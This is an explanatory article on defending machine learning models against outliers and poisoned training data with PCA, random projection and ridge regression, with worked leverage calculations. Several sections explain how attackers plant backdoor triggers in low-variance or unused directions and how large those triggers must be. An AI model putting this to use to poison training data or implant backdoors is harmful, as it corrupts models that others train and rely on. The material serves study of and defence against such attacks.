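# Dimensionality reduction as a defence against outliers and poisoned training data

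## What are outliers, poisoned points and projections?

Dimensionality reduction replaces data that have many features with data that have fewer. Statisticians use it to plot large datasets, engineers use it to save computation, and it also has a use in security. People who train a machine learning model, a program that fits its predictions to examples, often gather those examples from sources they do not control. Some of the examples may be wrong, either by accident or deliberately. If the correct examples vary mainly along a few directions, discarding the other directions removes some of the ways a bad example can do harm. Measuring how much of each example lies in the discarded directions can also show which examples to distrust.

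### Accidents and attacks

An outlier is a training point far from the pattern of the rest. NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, defines an outlier as "an observation that lies an abnormal distance from other values" and leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal. One common rule measures the width of the middle half of the data and flags anything more than one and a half widths beyond either edge. In the handbook's example of 90 measurements, the middle half runs from about 430 to 742, so the upper limit is 1,211. Only the largest value, 1,441, is above that limit, as the next largest is 1,068. The 1,441 could be a typing error or a rare but real event, and the rule doesn't show which, so NIST advises finding the cause before deleting anything.

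A poisoned point is one that an attacker has added or altered to change the trained model. It need not be an outlier; a photograph of a stop sign labelled "speed limit" has ordinary pixels. An estimate that withstands the worst possible corruption also withstands careless data entry, so statisticians treat accident and malice together as contamination, as does Kamath (2024) in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. The ordinary average does not withstand the worst corruption, because anyone who controls a single point can move the average as far as they like by moving that point far enough.

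Deleting the points far from the centre works fairly well with one feature but fails with many. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains that, with many features, outliers can shift the average considerably even though none of them is recognisable by itself. Suppose the clean data has d independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical clean point lies about √d from the centre, because small deviations add up over all the features. An attacker can put every poisoned point at that same distance, all in one direction, and a check on distance will pass them. If they make up a share ε of the data, they shift the average by ε√d. With 10,000 features and ε = 1%, that is a full standard deviation. Along the attacker's direction, though, the poisoned points sit at 100 while nearly all the clean ones lie between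 −3 and 3, so anyone who knew that direction could spot them immediately.

### What attackers want and what they can do

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error across ordinary inputs. Spam filters were an early target. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker fills messages with words from legitimate mail and gets those messages into the training set labelled as spam. The filter then gives legitimate mail higher spam scores.

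A targeted attack changes the model's predictions for a few chosen inputs without affecting the others. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, to some training examples and gives them a label of the attacker's choice. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, but behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning notes that backdoors are the only attacks that need control of both training and test data, since someone has to put the trigger in a test input.

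The attacker's aim affects whether ordinary testing will reveal the attack. A successful indiscriminate attack lowers the model's measured accuracy, but a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one on every test input that lacks the trigger. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, makes the same distinction for foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt to their own tasks). It separates availability attacks, which make the model less useful overall, from integrity attacks, which implant specific behaviour.

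How much of the data does the attacker control? Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, set the problem up as a game:

1. Nature supplies n clean points.
2. The attacker looks at them and adds m points of any kind.
3. The defender, who does not know which points are which, trains on all n + m, or on whatever survives a filter.

The contamination fraction ε is the share of bad points in the finished set, m/(n + m), but papers differ on the denominator. Steinhardt and colleagues divide the number of added points by the number of clean ones, so their "30% poisoned data" is 23% of the finished set. The difference hardly matters for small amounts. On a collection of film reviews, their attack raised a classifier's test error from 12% to 23% by adding 3%, even though the defender used the true class centres to remove outliers. On two image datasets,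 the same kind of defence kept the error to 4% or less after the attacks had added 30%.

Statisticians work with both weaker and stronger versions of this attacker. In Huber's classical contamination model, the attacker adds points without having seen the clean sample. In the strong contamination model, the attacker inspects the sample and replaces any share ε of it, and so can also delete informative clean points. Even Huber's weaker attacker limits how accurate any defence can be, including projection. Diakonikolas and Kane show that for bell-shaped (Gaussian) data, every estimate of the mean can be wrong by an amount proportional to ε, however much data the defender collects.

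An attacker who controls only the labels can carry out a label-flip attack, which leaves the features unchanged. In a clean-label attack, the attacker can alter only the examples, and somebody else labels them. NIST considers clean-label attacks realistic for malware detection, where anyone may submit a file but antivirus software or some other outside method labels it.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about them. The designer of an adaptive attack also knows the defence. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the defence and the clean data, following the security principle that a system should not depend on secrecy. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes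 an even stronger attacker, who knows the model's parameters at every step of training. Few real attackers will know this much, but a defence that works against this attacker also works against those who know less.

### Projection and principal components

A training example is stored as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is called the ambient dimension. The numbers may be raw features such as pixel values, or a neural network's internal activations for that example, which make up the example's representation. The vector is a point in a space with d axes. A subspace is a line, a plane or a flat higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin of that space. Analysts usually subtract the mean from the data first, so that the origin lies in the middle of the points.

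To project a point onto a subspace is to replace it by the nearest point in that subspace. If the perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, uₖ span the subspace, the projection of x is

Px = (u₁·x)u₁ + … + (uₖ·x)uₖ,

where u·x, the dot product, measures how far x reaches in the direction u. The subspace holds the retained directions. What remains, x − Px, lies in the discarded directions, and it (or its length) is the reconstruction residual. By Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of Px and of the residual add up to the squared length of x, so whatever the projection does not keep appears in the residual.

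Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the subspace by keeping the directions along which the data vary most. It uses the covariance matrix S, a d-by-d table in which each diagonal entry is the variance of one feature and each off-diagonal entry measures how much two features rise and fall together. The variance of the data along any unit vector u is uᵀSu. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) shows that the vector maximising this variance satisfies Su = λu, which means that multiplying u by S only rescales it. The vector u is called an eigenvector of S, and the factor λ, its eigenvalue, equals the variance along u. This direction is the first component, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The first k components span the k-dimensional subspace with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

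Four clean points in the plane show how this works: (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). Their mean is (0, 0). Each feature has variance (9 + 1 + 9 + 1)/4 = 5, and the covariance between the two is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the rising diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, with variance 5 + 3 = 8, and the falling diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, with variance 5 − 3 = 2. PCA with one component therefore keeps the rising diagonal, which accounts for 80% of the total variance. An attacker now adds the point (4, −4). We assume for now that the defender fitted the PCA before the attack.

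| Point | Projection | Residual | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 1.41 |
| (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | 1.41 |
| (−3, −1) | (−2, −2) | (−1, 1) | 1.41 |
| (−1, −3) | (−2, −2) | (1, −1) | 1.41 |
| (4, −4), poisoned | (0, 0) | (4, −4) | 5.66 |

Real data are often this lopsided. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth and find that two components account for more than 95% of the variance. They also warn that PCA depends on units. If one length is recorded in millimetres instead of metres, its variance grows a millionfold and it dominates the first component, so analysts often divide each feature by its standard deviation first. A more important limit for security is that PCA does not use labels, so a label-flip attack leaves the covariance matrix, the projections and the residuals unchanged.

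A random projection is chosen without using the data. The defender fills a k-by-d matrix with independent draws from a normal distribution, divides it by √k and multiplies every example by the result. *The Effectiveness of Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform for High Dimensional Optimization With Adversarial Outliers* (2020) calls this technique "data-oblivious", in contrast to the data-aware PCA. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma justifies it. For any n points and any tolerance δ, a number of dimensions proportional to (log n)/δ² is enough to keep the squared distance between every two points correct to within a fraction δ. This number does not depend on the original dimension d. An attacker cannot influence the projection's directions, because they do not depend on the data. But since the projection approximately preserves all distances, it also preserves an outlier's distance from the other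 points, whereas PCA can reduce that distance to zero, as it did for (4, −4).

### Suppressing and detecting

A defender can use a projection in two ways, which are easy to confuse because the mathematics is the same.

Suppressing means training on the reduced data, which doesn't require the defender to find out which points are bad. The defender replaces every training vector x by Px, trains the model on the result, and applies the same projection to every later input. A linear model, whose prediction is a weighted sum w·x of the features, then predicts w·Px, so two inputs that differ only in the discarded directions get the same prediction, whatever weights the training produced. If a backdoor's trigger is a vector t that the attacker adds to the input, and Pt = 0, adding it does not change the prediction.

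However, projection leaves the bad points in the training set. The point (4, −4) moves to (0, 0), in the middle of the clean data. If its label is false, that label still affects the model, though with much less leverage (a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a point's own label determines the fitted value there). Projection also removes any useful information that the clean points had in the discarded directions. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, proposed PCA as a defence against a different problem, inputs that an attacker alters at test time.

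Detecting means using the projection only to score each point. The defender removes the points with the most suspicious scores and trains on the rest, usually with all their original features. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes the general method, which is to fit an anomaly detector to the whole training set, including any poisoned points, and discard a fixed share of each class, such as the most anomalous 5%. This removes some clean points too, and if there was no attack, all the removed points are clean. But a poisoned point that the filter catches no longer has any influence, even through its label.

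One possible score is the length of the residual, which easily picks out (4, −4) in the table. Another is a point's position along an informative direction, such as the leading principal component. The "slab" defence that Steinhardt and colleagues study projects each point onto the line between the centres of the two classes and removes those that lie too far from their own centre along it.

The two scores can give opposite results. Suppose the defender has no clean data and must fit the PCA to all five points. The variance along the rising diagonal drops from 8 to 6.4, and the variance along the falling diagonal rises from 2 to 6.72. The single poisoned point has therefore made the falling diagonal, on which it lies, the leading direction. Its residual is now zero, while that of every clean point is 2.83, so filtering by residual would remove clean data and keep the poisoned point. Measured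 from the new mean along the leading direction, the poisoned point lies at 4.53 and the clean points lie between −2.55 and 0.28, so filtering by position would remove the poisoned point.

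## How does projection reduce the leverage of an outlier?

Projecting the poisoned point (4, −4) onto the rising diagonal moved it into the middle of the clean data, but its label stayed in the training set. How much that label can still change the model depends on the point's leverage. There is an exact theory of leverage for linear models fitted by least squares, which chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error on the training points.

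### The hat matrix

Put the n training points, poisoned ones included, into the rows of a matrix X with d columns, and put their labels into a vector y. Least squares gives the weights w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, so the model's fitted values for its own training points are

ŷ = Xw = Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The statistician John Tukey named H the hat matrix, because it turns y into ŷ ("y-hat"). The classic account comes from Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which fitted value i rises when label j rises by one. The leverage of point i is the diagonal entry,

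hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ.

If a point has leverage 0.9 and an attacker raises its label by 10, the fitted value at that point rises by 9. The hat matrix H depends only on the features, so a label-flip attack does not change any point's leverage.

The leverages add up to d, provided no feature is a linear combination of the others. Their sum is the trace of H (the sum of its diagonal entries). Moving the first factor of a matrix product to the end does not change the trace, so the trace of X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ equals the trace of (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX. This second product is the d-by-d identity matrix, whose trace is d. The average leverage is therefore d/n, and Hoaglin and Welsch suggest looking closely at any point with more than twice that.

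No leverage can exceed 1. H is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so hᵢ equals the sum of the squares of the entries in row i. One of those squares is hᵢ², so hᵢ ≥ hᵢ², which is only possible if hᵢ is between 0 and 1. A point with leverage 1 gets a fitted value equal to its label, whatever the label is. With as many features as training points (d = n), every point has leverage 1 and least squares fits every label exactly, including false ones.

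What happens if the defender deletes a point? Suppose the defender deletes point i, refits the model, and finds that the new model misses the point's label by eᵢ. Now put the point back, but give it the label that the new model predicts for it. Least squares returns the same weights again, since they already have the smallest total error on the other points and have no error on this one. Finally, restore the original label. The label moves by eᵢ, so the fitted value moves by hᵢeᵢ. If rᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ is the error of the model that did train on the point, then rᵢ = (1 − hᵢ)eᵢ, and so

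change in the point's fitted value = hᵢeᵢ = rᵢhᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves the same result by matrix algebra. Statisticians also call rᵢ a residual, but it is an error in the label and is unrelated to the reconstruction residual. It follows that a poisoned point with leverage 0.9 has a training error only a tenth of its real error, because training has pulled the model towards it. A defender who looks for large training errors can easily miss such a point.

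Hoaglin and Welsch use data on ten wooden beams to predict each beam's strength from a constant, its specific gravity and its moisture content. The ten leverages add up to 3, and beam 4 has the highest, 0.604, because it combines low specific gravity with low moisture in a way that no other beam does. Yet deleting beam 4 changes its fitted strength by only 0.256, while deleting beam 1, whose leverage is 0.418, changes beam 1's by 0.319, because beam 1's strength is further from the value predicted from the other nine beams. Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016), in *Influence Sketching*, write this relationship as "influence = discrepancy × leverage", and projection directly reduces only the leverage.

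### Why projection cannot raise leverage

Projecting onto k perpendicular directions replaces X with Z = XU, where the columns of U are the k directions, so each point has k coordinates instead of d. Each column of Z is a weighted sum of the columns of X. The column space of a matrix is the set of all weighted sums of its columns, so the column space of Z lies inside that of X.

The hat matrix is itself a projection, though in a different space. It takes a vector of n labels and returns the nearest vector in the column space of X. Let a be the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Then

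hᵢ = aᵀHa = |Ha|²,

which is the squared length of the projection of a onto the column space. Write H_Z for the hat matrix of the reduced data. Since the column space of Z lies inside that of X, projecting a onto the larger space and then onto the smaller one gives the same vector as projecting it onto the smaller one directly. The second step cannot lengthen a vector, so |H_Z a|² ≤ |Ha|². No point's leverage rises, and the total falls from d to k, as long as the projected data still vary in all k directions.

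The proof holds for any choice of directions, including those from PCA, random projection or even an attacker. It also holds if both versions of the model include an intercept (a constant term), because the smaller column space still lies inside the larger one.

For PCA there is also a formula that shows which points lose most. Wojnowicz and colleagues write the leverage of a point in centred data as a sum with one term for each principal component:

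hᵢ = zᵢ₁²/s₁ + zᵢ₂²/s₂ + … + zᵢ_d²/s_d,

where zᵢⱼ is the point's coordinate along component j and sⱼ is the sum of all the squared coordinates along that component. Every component hands out exactly one unit of leverage among the training points, however little the data vary along it. Where sⱼ is small, a modest distance is enough to take most of the unit. PCA discards the components with the smallest sⱼ, and the terms for those components disappear.

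### A hundred clean points and one poisoned point

Take a hundred clean points with two features and a model without an intercept. The squared coordinates sum to 100 on axis 1 and to 1 on axis 2, and the products of the two coordinates sum to zero. A typical clean point is therefore about 1 from the origin along axis 1 and 0.1 along axis 2. An attacker adds one point at (0, 3). The sum on axis 2 rises from 1 to 10, so

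XᵀX = diag(100, 10), and h = 3²/10 = 9/10.

The other hundred points share the remaining 1.1 units of leverage, nearly all of it on axis 1. After projection onto axis 1, the poisoned point sits at 0 and has leverage 0.

Suppose each clean label equals the point's first coordinate, so the correct weights are 1 and 0, and the attacker gives (0, 3) the label 10. Least squares on both features gives the weights 1 and 3, and the fitted value at the poisoned point is 9. On axis 1 alone, the weight is exactly 1, the same as without the poisoned point. PCA would choose axis 1 even with the poisoned point in the data, because the sum of squares is 100 along axis 1 and only 10 along axis 2, but an attacker can change that by moving the point far enough out.

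If the model has an intercept, the attacker keeps a little influence after projection. *Linear Model and Extensions* shows that a point's leverage is then 1/n plus a term that grows with its distance from the mean, so even a point at the centre has leverage 1/n. If the clean points average zero, the projected poisoned point has leverage 1/101, and its label of 10 raises every prediction by about 0.1. In the five-point example with (4, −4), the same calculation shows leverage falling from 0.81 to 0.20, which is high only because there are so few points.

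The fall from 0.9 to 0 depends on where the attacker put the point. If it were at (3, 0), the same distance from the origin, its leverage would be 9/109, or 0.083, both before and after projection onto axis 1. Its share of the total leverage would double, because the total drops from 2 to 1. *PCA leverage* (2015) relies on such points keeping their leverage to find outliers in brain-scan data. It computes leverage among the retained components and looks for points where it is high.

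Projection can cut a point's leverage sharply and still leave most of the error it causes on clean points. For a point at (3, 3), projection onto axis 1 lowers the leverage from 0.90 to 0.083. If the point's label is 13, which is 10 too high, the mean squared error on the clean points falls only from 0.089 to 0.076. With both features, the model fits nearly all of the label error by changing the weight on axis 2, and the weight on axis 1 rises only from 1 to 1.03. After projection, axis 2 is gone, so the weight on axis 1 rises to 1.28. Leverage measures a point's pull on its own fitted value, but the point's effect on other predictions depends on which weight changes to fit the error. Projection can shift that change to a direction in which clean inputs vary widely.

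### Many points with little leverage each

An attacker who controls several points can do damage even if each point has low leverage. According to *Linear Model and Extensions*, when s training points have identical features, none of them can have leverage above 1/s. Ten copies of (0, 3) have leverage 9/91 each, about 0.1, but together they account for 99% of the total leverage along axis 2, which is 1. A rule that flags points by leverage therefore becomes less sensitive as the attacker adds copies. Projection onto axis 1 still reduces the leverage of all ten to zero.

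Copies along the retained axis are harder to deal with. Suppose the defender has projected onto axis 1, and the attacker adds 25 points at 1, each labelled −4 instead of the correct 1. The least-squares weight is the sum of coordinate times label divided by the sum of squared coordinates, which is now (100 − 100)/125 = 0, so the poisoned points have cancelled the effect of the clean data. Yet each poisoned point has leverage 1/125, which is the average for the dataset.

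Deleting the points one at a time hardly shows the problem. For a model with a single weight, *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives the exact effect of deleting any set of points as the sum of xᵢrᵢ over the deleted points, divided by the sum of xᵢ² over the remaining points. Deleting one poisoned point therefore changes the weight by 4/124, or 0.03. Deleting all 25 changes it by 100/100, which restores the correct value of 1. This change is more than 25 times the effect of deleting one point, because each deletion also shrinks the denominator.

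Konrad and Kuschnig call such influence joint. Influence can also be masked, meaning that a point looks harmless until others are removed. In their example of five points, the point with the largest influence on its own is not in the most influential group of three, so a search that starts with it cannot find that group. Trying every group is impractical even for small datasets. With 100 points, checking every group of ten would take about 200 days at a microsecond per group. Konrad and Kuschnig give a fast algorithm that finds the most influential group exactly for a single weight. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) notes that how much two points mask each other depends on their errors, their leverages and the off-diagonal entry of the hat matrix that links them, so leverages alone are not enough to detect masking.

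The 25 points have unusually large training errors, so some defences, such as trimmed principal component regression, combine projection with discarding the points that fit worst. The attacker can respond by using more points with less extreme labels.

### Hard cutoffs and ridge regression

Principal component regression is least squares on the first k principal components. It keeps some directions whole and drops the rest. Ridge regression reduces the influence of low-variance directions more gradually. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, introduced it to stabilise estimates when features are strongly correlated, a problem that has nothing to do with attackers. It adds a positive number α, the penalty, to each diagonal entry of XᵀX:

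w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Along a component with sum of squares sⱼ, this multiplies the least-squares weight by sⱼ/(sⱼ + α), so components with sⱼ much larger than α keep almost all their weight and those with sⱼ much smaller lose almost all of it. The same factor multiplies the component's term in the leverage formula. *Principal Component Projection Without Principal Component Analysis* (2016) calls the result a "smooth projection", but warns that in many settings it is a very crude approximation to principal component projection.

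For the poisoned point at (0, 3) with label 10, the methods compare as follows. The correct weights are 1 and 0.

| Method | Leverage of the poisoned point | Weight on axis 1 | Weight on axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Ridge, α = 10 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 1.50 |
| Ridge, α = 90 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Projection onto axis 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Ridge can reduce the poisoned point's leverage to 0.09 only by nearly halving the weight on the useful axis. This is partly because the poisoned point weakens the effect of the penalty in its own direction. With clean data, α = 10 would multiply the weight on axis 2 by 1/11. The poisoned point raises the sum of squares on that axis from 1 to 10, which changes the factor to 1/2.

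Projection's hard cutoff looks better in this table because axis 2 contains nothing useful. If axis 2 did contain useful information, ridge would keep some of it and projection would lose it all. *A semi-automatic method to guide the choice of ridge parameter* (2012) compared the two methods on four simulated problems and found that ridge typically had lower systematic error in three of them. Both methods can go wrong when low-variance directions matter. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) found on three datasets that both tended to shrink such directions too much. In one of those datasets, which was synthetic, the twelfth component was the most important.

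*A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (Dhillon, Foster and colleagues, 2011) compares ridge regression with a version of principal component regression that has a hard cutoff, keeping every component whose variance is at least the ridge penalty. The expected excess error of the hard cutoff is never more than four times that of ridge, but ridge's can be any number of times that of the cutoff. This can happen when one strong component carries all the signal and many weak ones carry only noise, because a small penalty lets the noise in and a large one shrinks the signal, while a cutoff avoids both problems. The proof assumes independent noise in the labels, so the result applies to clean data and doesn't measure protection against an attacker.

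Another weakness of ridge is that people usually choose α from the training data. *Influence of single observations on the choice of the penalty parameter* (2019) shows that a single influential point can greatly change the chosen value. Choosing k from poisoned data carries a similar risk.

### Why random projection does not single out outliers

Random projection lowers total leverage from d to k, as PCA does, and no point's leverage rises. But it doesn't tend to discard the directions in which outliers stand out. In the two-axis example, projecting onto one random direction nearly always mixes the axes. The poisoned point's leverage averages 0.22 over all directions, but in about a fifth of draws it is still 0.45 or more, half its original value, whereas PCA always reduces it to 0.

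With many features, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma makes the point more generally. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives an elementary proof, which starts with the difference between two data points, rescaled to length 1:

1. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random k-dimensional subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as projecting a random vector onto a fixed one, so it is enough to look at the first k coordinates of a random unit vector.
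2. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and each has the same average, so the first k squares add up to k/d on average. Multiplying the projected vector by √(d/k) brings the average squared length back to 1.
3. The squared length stays close to its average, and the chance of missing it by more than a fraction δ falls exponentially as k grows. For large enough k, that chance is at most 2/n² for any one pair of points.
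4. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 1 − 1/n. At least one projection must therefore preserve every distance, and a slightly larger k makes the first draw very likely to work.

Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, quote the requirement k ≥ 24 ln n/(3δ² − 2δ³) and reduce it by at least 13%. For n = 10,000 points and a tolerance of δ = 20%, the original formula gives a minimum of k = 2,126 dimensions.

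*An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) contrasts PCA, which limits average distortion, with Johnson–Lindenstrauss projections, which limit worst-case distortion. PCA minimises the average over the whole dataset, so it can flatten one outlier almost completely while barely raising the average. A Johnson–Lindenstrauss projection limits the distortion of every distance, including the distances to poisoned points.

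Wojnowicz and colleagues instead used random projection to find influential points. They fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, to 2.3 million program files, each with 98,450 features and a label of "clean" or "malicious". Computing the hat matrix with all the features was infeasible, so they projected the data onto 5,000 random dimensions and calculated leverage there, with an adjustment for logistic regression. They then scored each file by combining its leverage with the classifier's error on it. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of files and retraining cut test accuracy from 99.47% to 90.24%, while deleting a random 10% cut it only to 99.45%. Because the scores also depend on the errors, the experiment doesn't isolate leverage, but the method still found influential files after random projection had removed 95% of the dimensions.

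## Why do directions that clean data hardly use help an attacker?

In least squares, the training points' leverages along each principal component add up to one, so poisoned points placed along a direction where the clean data barely vary can account for most of that total. The model can also learn almost any weight along such a direction without noticeably changing its predictions for clean inputs.

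This example reuses the hundred clean points from the leverage example, with labels equal to their first coordinates, and puts the poisoned point at (0, a) with the label 10. The sum of the clean points' squared coordinates on axis 2, which was 1 before, is now q. Least squares then gives axis 2 the weight 10a/(q + a²), and the poisoned point has leverage a²/(q + a²). If q = 0, all the clean points lie on axis 1, and the leverage is 1 for any nonzero a, however small. The model fits the false label exactly, and its predictions for clean points stay correct because their second coordinate is 0. The single poisoned point has created a backdoor, because anyone who later adds (0, a) to an input raises the prediction by 10.

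### Spare room in a linear classifier

Manoj and Blum (2021) work out how much room of this kind a classifier has in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. In their main example, the clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, and some linear classifier labels all of them correctly by the sign of w·x. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a trigger and gives them the label of the other class. The trigger must not change an example's correct label, or the attacker's label would be right.

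Let v be a unit vector perpendicular to the clean subspace, and let the trigger be av. Now replace the weights w by w + cv. A clean input x has v·x = 0, so its score does not change. A triggered input gets the score

(w + cv)·(x + av) = w·x + ca,

because w·v = 0. If ca is larger than any clean score, the triggered input always lands in the attacker's class. A weaker trigger only needs a larger c.

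For example, suppose the clean inputs are (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, so the weights (1, 0) classify both correctly. The attacker's trigger adds (0, 0.1) to an input. The weights (1, 20) still give the clean inputs scores of 1 and −1, but the triggered input (−1, 0.1) now scores −1 + 2 = 1.

An attacker can put a different trigger in each of the d − s perpendicular directions outside the clean subspace. The label attached to one trigger doesn't restrict the labels of the others, so a linear classifier can learn at least d − s unrelated rules as well as the correct one.

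Manoj and Blum generalise this count into what they call memorization capacity. It is the largest k for which there are k non-overlapping sets of inputs that the learner's class of models can label in all 2ᵏ ways, with each set labelled entirely +1 or entirely −1. For each labelling, the class must contain a classifier that produces it and still agrees with the correct classifier on clean data with probability 1. Clean data must therefore have zero probability of falling in any of these sets, because otherwise one of the two labels for a set would cause mistakes on clean data.

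Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity, counted only over sets that the attacker's triggers can produce, is at least one, and cannot succeed if it is zero. When the capacity is at least one, some classifier makes no mistakes on either the clean or the poisoned training points, so a learner that minimises training error will find that classifier or another with no training mistakes. Given enough points of each kind, standard learning theory guarantees that any such classifier also does well on new clean inputs and usually gives new triggered inputs the label the attacker wants. The number of poisoned points required depends on the complexity of the model class and the attacker's desired success rate, but not on the number of clean points, so the contamination fraction can shrink towards zero as the clean dataset grows.

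A linear classifier can also have zero capacity. Manoj and Blum show this for classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, when the clean data fill a convex region (one with no dents or holes) and have some chance of landing in every part of it. If two such classifiers disagree anywhere inside the region, they disagree on a whole wedge of it. Clean data fall in that wedge, so a classifier that assigns the attacker's chosen label there must misclassify some clean data.

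More flexible models can have spare capacity even when the data fill the space. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label changes s times across that range, but the learner allows up to d changes. Isolating a single point takes two extra changes, so the attacker can plant false labels at about (d − s)/2 points. Removing unused directions does not reduce this spare capacity.

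### Random triggers and limits on the weights

An attacker who doesn't know which directions are unused may still be able to use a random one. The projection of a random unit vector in d dimensions onto an s-dimensional subspace has an average squared length of s/d, so when d is much larger than s, nearly all of the vector lies outside the subspace. If clean data with 3,072 features lies in a 50-dimensional subspace, the projection has a length of about 0.13.

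This small part can still do some harm to the attack, because it moves each example slightly within the clean subspace and could push it over the correct boundary. Manoj and Blum therefore assume a margin γ, meaning that every clean input lies at least γ from the boundary. They prove that a random trigger works with a failure probability of at most β once d is at least a constant times

s·log(s/β)/γ².

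Adding features that clean data do not use therefore makes the attack easier, even for someone who has never seen the data.

Limiting the size of the weights makes short triggers harder to plant. Suppose the learner must give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side, using weights w of length at most 1/γ, which is enough for the clean data. To flip an example, the trigger t must move its score from −1 or lower to 1 or higher, so w·t ≥ 2 and the weights must have length at least 2/|t|. If the trigger's length is at most γ, this is at least twice the limit. With enough poisoned points, the learner cannot fit all the training data, so the defender can tell that something is wrong. In the small example above, the correct weights have length 1 and the backdoored weights have length 20.

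### When clean data vary a little

Few real datasets leave a direction completely unused. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) study low-variance directions as well as unused ones in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. Their attacker adds the same trigger to a random share of the training examples, gives those examples the same label, and uses the trigger at test time. They count the attack as successful if the model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both stay within a constant factor of a clean model's error as the dataset grows.

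Overlap between clean and triggered inputs makes the attack harder, because the model has to give the same answer for both and so does worse on one of them. The best trigger therefore moves examples to where clean data are rarest. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance matrix and a trigger of fixed length, Wang and colleagues prove that the best direction is the eigenvector with the smallest variance.

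They also work out how long the trigger t has to be. Along a direction with variance σ², the overlap shrinks exponentially in |t|²/σ², while a clean model's error typically shrinks only as a power of the number of examples n. For the overlap to shrink as fast as the error, |t|² has to grow in proportion to σ² ln n. Going from a thousand examples to a million therefore makes the required trigger only about 1.4 times as long. If clean data take a single value along some direction, there is no overlap, and a trigger of any length succeeds.

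Wang and colleagues tested the theory on 100 training points drawn from two Gaussian classes in the plane, with a variance of 3 along the line between the class centres and 0.5 across it. They poisoned 20% of the points, using triggers of three lengths at five angles, and repeated each combination 20 times. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs, and the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed along the low-variance axis. But that axis is also perpendicular to the line between the centres, so the experiment doesn't show which property helped.

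Their image experiments test trigger strength more directly. They put a square patch in the corner of images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they raised the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30, out of 255, the share of images with the patch that received the attacker's label rose from 87% to 99%.

They also compared four published attacks on CIFAR-10. Relative to the standard deviation, the three newer attacks made larger changes in low-variance dimensions than BadNets, a simple patch attack. This fits the theory but does not show that the attacks work because of the direction of their changes.

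### Why a stronger training trigger can weaken the attack

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about trigger strength, but they fix the trigger used at test time. For example, an attacker may only be able to put a small sticker on a real stop sign, but can make the sticker in the training images as strong as they like.

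The two-axis example reproduces both results. The table shows how much a test trigger changes the prediction, which is the trigger's length times the weight on axis 2.

| Training trigger a | Test trigger also a, q = 1 | Test trigger 0.5, q = 1 | Test trigger 0.5, q = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.5 | 0.46 |

If the attacker can reuse the training trigger at test time, a stronger one always has more effect. If the test trigger is fixed at 0.5, the effect rises to a peak and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger. A weak training trigger barely changes the weights. A very strong one lets the model fit the false label with a tiny weight, which has little effect when the test trigger is small. More clean variance (q = 9 instead of 1) lowers the peak and moves it to a stronger training trigger.

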